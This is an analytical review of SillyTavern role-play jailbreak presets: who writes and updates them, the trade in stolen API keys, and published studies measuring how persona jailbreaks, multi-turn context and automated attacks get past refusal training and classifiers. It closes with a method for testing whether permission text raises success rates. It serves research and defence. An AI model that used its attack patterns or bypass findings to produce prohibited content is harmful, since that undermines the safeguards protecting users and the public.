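Some members of these communities can retrain an open model on their own computer or write a jailbreak for a commercial one. They read and share academic papers on jailbreaking. Others told fellow Reddit users they lacked technical knowledge and asked for help, or relied on ready-made presets. CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors*, which includes an interview with Siegel, describes a similar gap between skilled members and people who fill in a template on a website.

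A preset lets someone benefit from its author's skill without learning it. Hana's user can load a file with forty prompts, choose Jubei's card and start the first Go lesson without reading any of the prompts.

Graphika doesn't count the authors, but an older study of jailbreak prompts, *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), does. It covers 1,405 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, collected from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. Most were for ChatGPT, so the study describes an early stage of jailbreaking and not SillyTavern presets in particular.

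The researchers linked 803 accounts to these prompts. Of those, 632 shared a jailbreak only once, while 28 kept revising and sharing them for more than 100 days. The most active account, on Discord, shared 36 jailbreaks in 250 days and moved from prompts for GPT-3.5 to prompts for newer models such as GPT-4 and Bard.

The 28 persistent accounts, 3.5% of the total, shared an average of nine prompts each, or about 250 prompts and roughly 18% of the collection. Casual contributors also supplied a large part, since the 632 people who shared only once could account for up to 45% of it. Some people may have used several accounts.

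Most jailbreaks soon disappeared. Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts into 131 groups by similar wording and found that about nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small groups came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, compared with 24 accounts and 208 days for the larger groups. The researchers suggest that people copy and adapt a prompt when it works. That is plausible, but a memorable name or a popular author could have the same effect.

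Anonymous posting makes it hard to measure anyone's influence on 4chan. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examines a different community there, one that makes sexual images of people without their consent. Among users who posted under a name, the ten most active wrote 61 of the 100 posts with the most engagement. But more than 95% of all posts were anonymous, so the researchers could follow only 391 named users. A study of preset authors on 4chan would face the same problem, although aliases in file names would help identify some of them.

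### From a broken preset to a new version

A typical update might start when Hana's user posts an error message in a forum. The preset's author finds the cause and uploads a new version, which other users try and discuss. There is evidence for each step, but most of it comes from different communities.

Providers document some of the changes that start this cycle, but others are harder to identify. If a model starts refusing a scene, the provider may have changed a safety classifier, or the refusal may have happened by chance.

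Users do report failures, at least on hosted role-play sites. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found 169 posts across nine forums that complained about filters and policies. Another 133 complained about updates to an app or model. One Character.AI user in Kieserman and colleagues' study wrote that the filter had changed within the past few days. These posts show that people notice changes quickly, but users of hosted sites generally can't respond by loading a new SillyTavern preset.

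Some evidence also shows authors revising their work. On Character.AI, some creators take a character offline to rework it after it behaves badly, or warn users that a new one may be unpredictable. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts were longest on average in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT with stronger security. Authors may have added text to get past the new safeguards, but monthly averages can't show why any one author made a change.

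A public version history shows what maintaining ordinary role-play settings involves. Virt-io's *SillyTavern-Presets* shares files for several open-weight models on Hugging Face, which records every change. The history of one folder contains 46 changes between 1 April and 22 May. It gives no year, but many entries mention Llama 3, which Meta released on 18 April 2024. All but one of the changes are dated 18 April or later.

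Most changes to presets are small. Virt-io rewrote instructions so that models would follow character cards more closely, deleted a line that wasted tokens and reworded the text that introduces the model's reply. Several uploads of version 2.0 appeared on 16 May, followed the same day by one labelled "ChatML v2.0 fix???" (ChatML is a format that marks who wrote each message). The next day's entry is "change one word", and on 18 May Virt-io removed a line break and then added one.

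In one entry, Virt-io thanks another user for a formatting fix, so at least one change came from an outside suggestion. Another entry contains only the word "Jailbreak" and a user's name. The history doesn't show how Virt-io tested the changes or whether users preferred the results.

People who write jailbreaks for commercial models probably make similar small corrections, but their job is harder because a company can add a classifier to its model at any time, whereas a downloaded open-weight model stays the same. They may learn of the new classifier only when users complain.

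Finally, users compare results. Shen and colleagues found that comments on jailbreak posts often discussed whether the prompt worked. Fortune (2023) described a more organised version, a website where visitors could try jailbreak prompts and vote them up or down by how well they worked. The site's founder said that getting an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give was like unlocking the next level of a video game.

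The site's votes show that different prompts became popular at different times. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses these votes to simulate how people choose a jailbreak. A simulated novice picks each prompt with a probability equal to its share of the net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). If three prompts have 60, 30 and 10 net votes, the novice picks the first 60% of the time.

A simulated experienced user instead chooses by recent gains in votes. If the first prompt has just gained one vote, the second none and the third nine, this user picks the third prompt 90% of the time. Both types of user are assumptions rather than observations of how real novices and experts choose, but the example shows how an old favourite could keep attracting newcomers after experienced users had moved on.

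Votes and comments can also make a preset look better than it is. Suppose 200 people each try a preset once and it works for 20 of them. If half of those who succeed post about it, but only one in twenty of those who fail do, the thread will have ten reports of success and nine of failure. A reader would conclude that the preset works about half the time, when it really works 10% of the time.

Even an accurate success rate wouldn't show what difference the preset made unless users also ran the same scene without it. Graphika describes users often experimenting and sharing results, but not routinely making this comparison.

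None of these sources follows a single preset from the first complaint to a tested new version, so the overall cycle is an inference. It is a fairly safe one, because presets break, users complain, and authors publish new versions.

### Disagreements about minors and acceptable scenarios

These communities disagree about what people should be able to role-play and who should have access. Graphika's account of the access debate is inconsistent. Its summary describes mixed views on whether minors should be allowed on sites with explicit characters, but its detailed findings describe agreement among Reddit users that people under 18 should stay off such sites. CyberScoop repeats the claim that the communities have reached no consensus.

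Opinion may be more divided outside Reddit, but Graphika gives no examples of people arguing for minors' access. Graphika links the Reddit discussion to reports that Character.AI had tightened its moderation after the suicide of a teenage user. Some adults may therefore want minors to leave to protect them, while others may mainly want to avoid stricter filters.

Views on fictional scenarios differ more clearly. Some Reddit users thought sexualized characters who appear to be minors went too far, while contributors to 4chan's technology board showed little concern. In 404 Media's earlier interviews, an anonymous card maker said explicit role-play was harmless as long as people followed the law. The card maker had also experimented with morally questionable scenarios because others enjoyed them.

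Authors also mark disturbing characters with a warning tag borrowed from fan fiction. The tag helps people avoid scenes they don't want to read, but it doesn't stop anyone from publishing them.

Graphika counted more than 10,000 characters presented as sexualized minors, and some of their pages advertised use with commercial models. Almost all of that count comes from one site, where the analysts found 7,140 characters with one kind of label and about 4,000 with another. They don't say how many characters had both labels, so the number of separate characters could be well below 10,000 if the overlap was large.

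Their keyword searches could also have missed characters whose creators avoided the obvious words, so the true number could be higher. The analysts did not talk to these characters, so the count is evidence of what people published, but not of how often the commercial models produced the role-play.

Graphika also has a commercial reason to emphasise threats. On the web page for the report by López G. and colleagues, the company invites readers to use its monitoring platform and says it has briefed more than 60 government agencies. Still, the report includes pictures of many of the pages it describes, and even the lowest possible count of these characters is in the thousands.

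### The trade in API keys

Using a preset for a commercial model requires access to that model, which some people get through another person's API key. Graphika identified eight services on 4chan that offered access to commercial models, and found users of 4chan and Discord reselling access to keys they had acquired. Exchanging keys violates the providers' terms of service.

In later accounts, role-players are only a small part of this trade. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard into resellers who combine many keys and sell access at a discount. Some of the access comes from abused free trials or stolen credit cards. The market appears to be mostly in China, and its buyers want cheap tokens, access from restricted countries or data for training other models.

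Criminals also steal access. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examines data that malware stole from 5,871 computers in 162 countries, including thousands of login sessions that still worked. The security company Sophos found keys for sale on criminal forums. Neither company estimates how much of the stolen access people use for role-play.

Stolen keys make bans less effective. If the provider closes the account a key belongs to, the owner loses access, but the person who used the stolen key can continue with another.

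### What public posts leave out

The people most involved in jailbreaking may be the least willing to discuss it in public. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking others not to post certain prompts on public sites, to avoid detection. One group of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to public websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, so a researcher who read only Reddit would have learned of them almost five months late.

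Card makers were wary of outsiders as well. While 404 Media was preparing its article, someone impersonated the reporter on an image board and pretended to be looking for interviews. A person who warned the reporter about this also said the research might attract death threats.

Forum posts may also understate how common sexual role-play is. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit forums about AI companions, found that sexual role-play was the main subject of less than 8% of the posts about relationships with AI, while companionship and romance were each about six times as common. But some forums ban explicit material, and people may keep such details private. The researchers also gave each post only one topic, so a post about companionship that mentioned sex counted as companionship.

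These figures don't contradict Graphika's, because Graphika searched for harmful characters and found many, while *Me and My Bot* measured what people chose to write about. Neither study can show what share of role-play is sexual or harmful.

Newer research supports Graphika's concern about the characters but explains less about the presets. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) found few restrictions on abusive role-play for adults on Character.AI and Chub AI. This seems to conflict with the many complaints about Character.AI's filter in Kieserman and colleagues' study. Both can be true if the filter is inconsistent, as some of those users said it was, because the site could then interrupt a kiss in one chat and still offer characters built around abuse.

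McGlynn and colleagues reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 on chatbots and violence against women and girls. Nine of the 12 used data from 2023 or earlier, when people were writing jailbreaks for models that are now obsolete.

The places where people share jailbreaks have also changed. In December 2025, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that Reddit had banned its ChatGPT jailbreak forum, which had supplied 225 of the prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection. Some members may have stopped sharing jailbreaks, but others could have moved to private chat groups, which researchers would need an invitation to join.

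## How well do these methods work, and which safeguards hold?

Shen and colleagues also tested the jailbreaks they had collected. Their study, "Do Anything Now", is named after an early jailbreak, usually called DAN, that asks the model to play a character free of its maker's rules. This kind of jailbreak, which researchers call a persona prompt, is probably the closest thing in published tests to the permission text in a role-play preset.

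### What the 2023 tests found

The 1,405 jailbreaks came from a set of 15,140 prompts collected from 14 forums, chat servers, websites and datasets. To group the jailbreaks by wording, the researchers measured how many character changes it would take to turn one prompt into another, linked the prompts that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to find clusters.

The researchers then chose five prompts from each of 11 large groups and had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted at the time, from fraud and malware to pornography and legal advice. They asked every question five times with each of the 55 prompts, for a total of 107,250 samples, and also asked the questions without a jailbreak. An answer counted as a success only if it did what the question asked. If the question asked how to make malware, a general description of malware was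 a failure.

GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of questions asked plainly and 68.5% of those asked with a jailbreak. Jailbreaks raised GPT-4's rate from 44.2% to 68.5%, but raised the rate for Google's PaLM 2 only from 52.8% to 55.5%. The best single prompt came close to 100% on both OpenAI models. Long prompts had no clear advantage over short ones.

These rates are now history, and some of them were out of date before the year ended. The researchers repeated the test on three dated versions of GPT-3.5:

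| Version of GPT-3.5 | Plain question | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The November version answered the plain questions about as often as before, but adding a jailbreak now made an answer much less likely. With some of these prompts, it refused to add one and one. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard that detected the jailbreak prompts themselves. If so, it was easy to evade, because a reworded version of the best prompt succeeded up to 85.7% of the time.

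People kept sharing jailbreaks after they had stopped working well. The DAN group spread for 276 days and died out in October 2023, but new prompts were still appearing in three of the other large groups in December, a month after the November version of the model came out. Some users may have stayed on an older version, and others may not have known that the jailbreaks now worked less well. A preset's age and popularity are therefore weak evidence of whether it works today.

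### The same kind of prompt on newer models

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) retested DAN on models from several generations. They allowed five attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, with and without the DAN prompt, and counted a request as a success if any of the five attempts worked.

| Model | Plain request | With DAN |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vicuna | 58% | 95% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 8% |
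| Llama 3 | 16% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 1% |

On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, asking directly for a harmful answer worked better than using a well-known persona prompt. Two other well-known persona prompts never worked on either model. Luo and Han think modern safety training covers these fixed personas, which seems right, since the prompts have been public for years and any company can train against them.

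Jailbreaking in general still worked, though. In the same study, an attack that hides the request inside another task succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% of those to Claude Sonnet 4, with 36 attempts allowed. Both models are now old. Luo and Han left out the strongest commercial models because hardly any attack worked on them in trial runs.

By contrast, *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) reports that DAN prompts succeeded in 31.8% of conversations in a contest where people tried to make a model break its instructions, excluding one unusually easy task. Some tasks involved extracting a secret word or the system prompt, so this isn't a success rate for dangerous content. But it suggests that a persona prompt can still help someone who is prepared to keep talking.

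In a larger and broader test of role-play, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then inside jailbreaks. The average rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. Role-play and template jailbreaks had the highest rate, at 35.7%, compared with 12% to 15% for attacks that only changed a request's spelling or encoding.

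The average combines very different results. The rate rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models but fell for three of the five larger ones (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6). Maple and colleagues can't tell whether those models recognised the jailbreaks or just failed to understand some of them. *JailMeter* (2026), which compares 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, likewise finds that newer models in a family are harder to jailbreak, and that small models sometimes look safe because they can't follow a complicated prompt.

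The automated judge in the MLCommons test was also unreliable. On a sample that people had checked, it missed 16.4% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. It must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe answers in the main test, because the total share it rated unsafe there was only about half of 37.9%. This is probably because clear refusals are easier to judge than the answers in the sample. Still, the exact percentages are less reliable than the large differences.

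Almost all of these tests use a single message, but a role-play can run to hundreds. The effect of a longer conversation seems to depend heavily on the model. In *Automating Deception* (2025), an automated attack got GPT-4o Mini to answer 0.7% of illegal requests without the earlier conversation and 33.5% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only 0.2% even with the conversation. A preset that fails on the first message may therefore still work later in a long role-play on some models.

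### Characters on role-play sites

Characters on role-play sites answer harmful questions without anyone loading a preset. Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) tested 16 popular sites, including Character.AI, JanitorAI and Chub AI, in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*. They presented the study at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026.

The researchers picked 100 popular characters and 100 others on each site. They took 5,000 questions from the harder part of an existing safety test and added no jailbreaks of their own. The questions covered 16 categories, such as fraud, adult content and security threats. Each set of 100 characters answered the whole list, with each character taking 50 questions and starting a new chat for each question. An automated judge rated the answers.

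On average, the sites gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The sites ranged from about 39% for LoveScape to 80% for Joyland, and none of the general-purpose models reached 25%. Few of the characters' safe answers were refusals, except on JanitorAI, where 28% of them were.

The gap was not mainly due to adult content. Wei and colleagues didn't count it against characters that were allowed to write it, and this correction made little difference. Security threats, manipulation and illegal activities had the highest rates of unsafe answers, with medians around 80%. On false beliefs and unfair portrayals of groups, the median site gave unsafe answers about 60% of the time, while the general models almost never did.

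Some characters were much worse than others on the same site:

| Trait | Unsafe answers compared with the site's average |
|---|---:|
| Villain, criminal or sex worker | more than 15 points higher |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt | about 13 points higher |
| Enemy of the user | 8 points higher |
| Friend of the user | 4 points lower |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | about 10 points lower |

Popular characters were less safe than the others on 13 of the 16 sites, and the difference was statistically significant on eight of those. A program that used traits such as popularity could identify the less safe characters fairly well, although the researchers made its task easier by leaving out characters of middling safety.

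The characters made threats, as villains in a story would, but they also gave advice on real crimes, which is useful outside the story. Because the traits overlap, with cruel characters more likely to be enemies and criminals, the table can't show which trait matters or whether changing one word in a card would change the answers.

The study is only indirect evidence about SillyTavern. Many of these sites run their own models, often trained further to stay in character and write sexual scenes, which may have weakened the models' refusals. A SillyTavern user who sends a preset to Claude or Gemini can't retrain the model, and the provider's safeguards remain in place. The study's comparison with general models also can't separate the effects of the model, the hidden instructions and the character, because all three differ at once. Separating them would require loading the same characters into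 a front-end and running them on one commercial model, with and without a preset.

### What request text can reach

A preset is text, so it is most likely to defeat safeguards that depend on how the main model responds to text. Refusal training is the most vulnerable, because the card, the preset, the story and a prefill (where the provider allows one) can all make a refusal less likely.

The provider's rules on authority are vulnerable in the same way, because the model has to follow them while processing preset text stating that they don't apply.

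Luo and Han found that safeguards can be weak when they only add text to the prompt. They tested several ways of adding safety instructions or examples on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and these reduced the attacks' success by 2% to 31%. Separate guard models generally did much better. The best pair that checked requests reduced success by 87%, and one pair that checked the conversation after the reply reduced it by 84%.

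A classifier also processes the user's text, but it doesn't have to play Jubei or follow the system prompt. An output classifier can also check the model's reply, so if that reply contains working instructions for a weapon, the long story that led to them matters less.

Combining several layers of safeguards worked best. Luo and Han's most protective combination cut the success of five strong attacks by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The attacks were not adapted to these guards, so a determined attacker might do better.

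Role-players would notice that the same combination of guards also blocks some harmless requests. It rejected about 8% of 250 harmless questions chosen because they sound alarming, including questions about the credit card details of fictional characters. Without the extra guards, both models answered all 250. A lighter pair of guards rejected only 1.2% but let more attacks through.

Role-play is particularly difficult for input classifiers. Shen and colleagues mapped jailbreaks and ordinary prompts by meaning and found that most of the jailbreaks lay close to prompts about games, players and stories. A filter that blocked everything in that area would also block many harmless prompts, such as requests for Go lessons.

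Wei and colleagues' conference slides give the example of a user who tells a harsh anime character that they feel suicidal. A stock refusal breaks character, and a blocked message may only confuse the user. But the reply that best suits the character could be cruel enough to put the user in danger. The researchers want sites to document how safe each character is and let users choose. That may work for rude characters, but it seems inadequate for someone in a crisis, who is unlikely to check safety ratings.

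Action against accounts is the safeguard least affected by the text of a request. A preset can't restore a banned account, although its user may find another key. Providers can also act before a ban. Luo and Han note that Anthropic may apply stricter filters to accounts with repeated violations, so the same preset could work for one user and fail for another on the same day. But providers usually act against an account only after the model has answered at least once.

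### What the strongest classifiers cover

The best-documented classifiers on a commercial model are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant mainly to stop the model from helping with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested many jailbreaks on ten questions about chemical weapons. The model blocked 14% of the attempts on its own and 95% with the classifiers. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points.

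*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a stronger version of the classifiers that uses less compute and blocks fewer harmless requests. The new version targets requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had people attack it, and none of them found a single jailbreak that reliably got detailed answers to all the target questions.

The classifiers can still be beaten. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested an automated attack that searches for text the classifier will miss. The attack got past the deployed classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts. A few other jailbreaks also got through often, though they made the answers worse, and most of the rest almost never did. The safeguard is therefore strong against ordinary jailbreaks but much weaker against a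 skilled attacker. The automated attack takes resources and persistence, but a preset could carry the result of one person's search to users who need neither.

These tests did not target sexual fiction. If a user gets Claude to write the love scene between Sato and his wife, the preset may have overcome Claude's training, but it has not bypassed a classifier designed to block content about nerve gas.

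OpenAI's moderation tool, which Shen and colleagues tested in 2023, does cover sexual content, along with violence, hate and other categories. It lowered the average success rate of jailbreaks on questions about pornography by 11 percentage points, from 84% to about 72%, and that of the most effective prompt by 34 points. The tool checks for explicit text, but an answer can break a rule about pornography without being explicit, so a general filter like this may catch an obvious sex scene and miss a more suggestive one.

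A provider may use several classifiers of very different strength. It has good reason to put the most effort into detecting requests about weapons, because one correct answer could contribute to many deaths and a false alarm rarely affects an ordinary user. But a strict classifier for sexual fiction would interrupt many harmless stories, and providers disagree on whether to forbid sexual fiction at all.

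### Does success with erotica carry over to weapons?

Users often judge a jailbreak by whether it produces a sex scene. This is a poor test of what else it can do, because many models will discuss sex without much persuasion. Shen and colleagues used the same 55 jailbreaks on every subject, so their results allow a direct comparison:

| Subject | GPT-3.5, plain | GPT-3.5, jailbreak | PaLM 2, plain | PaLM 2, jailbreak |
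|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pornography | 76.7% | 83.8% | 69.3% | 44.6% |
| Malware | 8.7% | 64.0% | 52.0% | 54.3% |
| Physical harm | 11.3% | 60.3% | 26.0% | 32.2% |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | 12.7% | 49.3% |

A jailbreak's success on one subject was a poor guide to its success on another. On GPT-3.5, jailbreaks for questions about pornography succeeded 84% of the time, but the plain questions worked almost as well. On PaLM 2, the same jailbreaks made answers about pornography less likely and answers about illegal activity much more likely.

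The newer MLCommons results show a similar pattern. Under attack, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.7% to 17.9% for weapons of mass harm and from 1.6% to 16.7% for violent crime. For sexual content it fell slightly, from 20.3% to 17.7%. Each of the eight models received only 24 plain requests per subject, giving 192 answers, so chance could easily explain the small fall but is less likely to explain the rises of 14 and 15 points.

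A jailbreak can only add much where the model usually refuses, and the models in this test already answered many of the sexual requests, so the result doesn't necessarily show that jailbreaks are more worrying for weapons than for sex. The models were also all open-weight, without the weapons classifiers that Anthropic puts around Claude. On a model with those classifiers, a prompt could overcome the refusal training for both subjects and still get only the sexual content, because the classifiers could block the weapons answer.

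Conversation history can also affect different requests in opposite ways. *Automating Deception* found that adding it made GPT-4o more vulnerable on average, but made offensive requests less likely to succeed than when they were sent as a single direct message.

On the sites Wei and colleagues studied, characters that could write adult content gave more unsafe answers overall, and the difference was statistically significant on five sites. The researchers suggest that training or prompting a model for sexual content may weaken its other safeguards, which would matter more to a site with its own model than to a SillyTavern user. Another possible explanation is that people who write adult characters write more villains.

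None of these studies shows directly whether the presets that are best at eliciting erotica are also the best at extracting instructions for a weapon or a cyberattack, because they report averages over many prompts. A researcher would need to score a large set of presets on both and see whether the rankings agree.

Instructions for an attack also have to be correct, whereas a love scene only has to please the reader. A model playing a samurai could write instructions that sound technical but don't work, and people have sometimes hoped that this would limit the damage from jailbreaks.

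Zhu and colleagues found that the accuracy models lose when jailbroken offers less protection than one might expect. They gave Claude models multiple-choice science questions with 28 different jailbreaks and compared the scores with those on the same questions without jailbreaks. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6, with the most thinking allowed, lost 7.7%. Jailbreaks based on role-play and similar methods lowered scores by less than 10% in every model above Haiku. Losses tended to be larger with longer jailbreaks and on questions that needed more reasoning. A strong model can therefore still answer biology questions well when jailbroken, although a multiple-choice test is very different from laboratory work.

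### What a sound test would look like

In the sword fight example, a preset's author might want to know whether a paragraph of permission text helps Claude write the scene. To test this, the author needs to send one request with the paragraph and one without, using the same card, chat history and settings. The author also has to decide in advance whether to include any lorebook entry that would otherwise appear by chance, or the two requests may differ in ways the author doesn't notice.

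Comparing the whole preset with no preset is also useful, but a better result wouldn't show that the permission text had any effect, because the full preset also changes the style, length and perhaps the temperature.

The model version has to stay the same, because Shen and colleagues found that the same prompts worked on the June version of GPT-3.5 but mostly failed in November. Even a fixed version may not be enough on a commercial API, because the provider can change a classifier without changing the model. It would be sensible to alternate the two requests on the same day and from the same account.

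Both requests then need many attempts. If the model writes the scene in a proportion *p*₁ of attempts without the paragraph and *p*₂ with it, and the author makes *n* attempts each way, the standard error of the difference is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*).

If the success rate is 40% without the paragraph and 60% with it, the difference is 20 points. After ten attempts each, the 95% margin of error is about 43 points, so the paragraph might raise the success rate a lot or lower it. After 100 attempts each, the margin is about 14 points, and the author can be fairly confident that the paragraph helps.

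*ADVERSA* (2026) tested current models with an automated attacker, which succeeded in two of five conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 and one of five each with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. With so few conversations, two successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The results are therefore almost useless for ranking the three models, especially since the attacking model refused to take part in some of the turns against Gemini.

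The scoring should separate requests the provider permits from those it prohibits, because a single "success rate" would treat correcting a needless refusal the same as a jailbreak. Including ordinary requests also helps, because a preset that triggers a safeguard could make the model refuse a Go lesson, much as GPT-3.5 refused to do sums.

Finally, somebody has to read the answers, because a reply can avoid refusing and still be useless, and a judge that only looks for apologies will count it as a success. For fiction, readers could compare the quality of the scenes without knowing which request produced each one. For dangerous subjects, testers can use harmless questions with known answers, as Zhu and colleagues did, to check the quality of answers without producing something like a weapon recipe.

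The larger studies meet some of these conditions:

| Study | Same request with and without | Fixed model version | Repeated samples | Permitted and prohibited content separate | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Luo and Han | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Maple and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
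| Wei and colleagues | No | No | No | Partly | No |

"Partly" covers several different shortcomings. Shen and colleagues tried harmless questions only on the November model, and they checked whether answers were specific but not whether they were correct. Luo and Han used harmless questions to test the defences but not the jailbreaks, and they couldn't control what providers changed around the closed models. Maple and colleagues scored how much an answer would help somebody do harm, but didn't check whether the answer would work. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on science questions and used a separate, much smaller set of harmful questions for the classifier. Wei and colleagues allowed for adult content but not for other things a fictional villain might reasonably say.

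None of the five studies tested a SillyTavern preset. The closest prompts they tested were personas from 2023, which are shorter than many presets and were used without a character card, a lorebook or a hundred messages of story. Someone who writes presets could run the sword-fight test on a current model in an afternoon, for the price of a few hundred replies.
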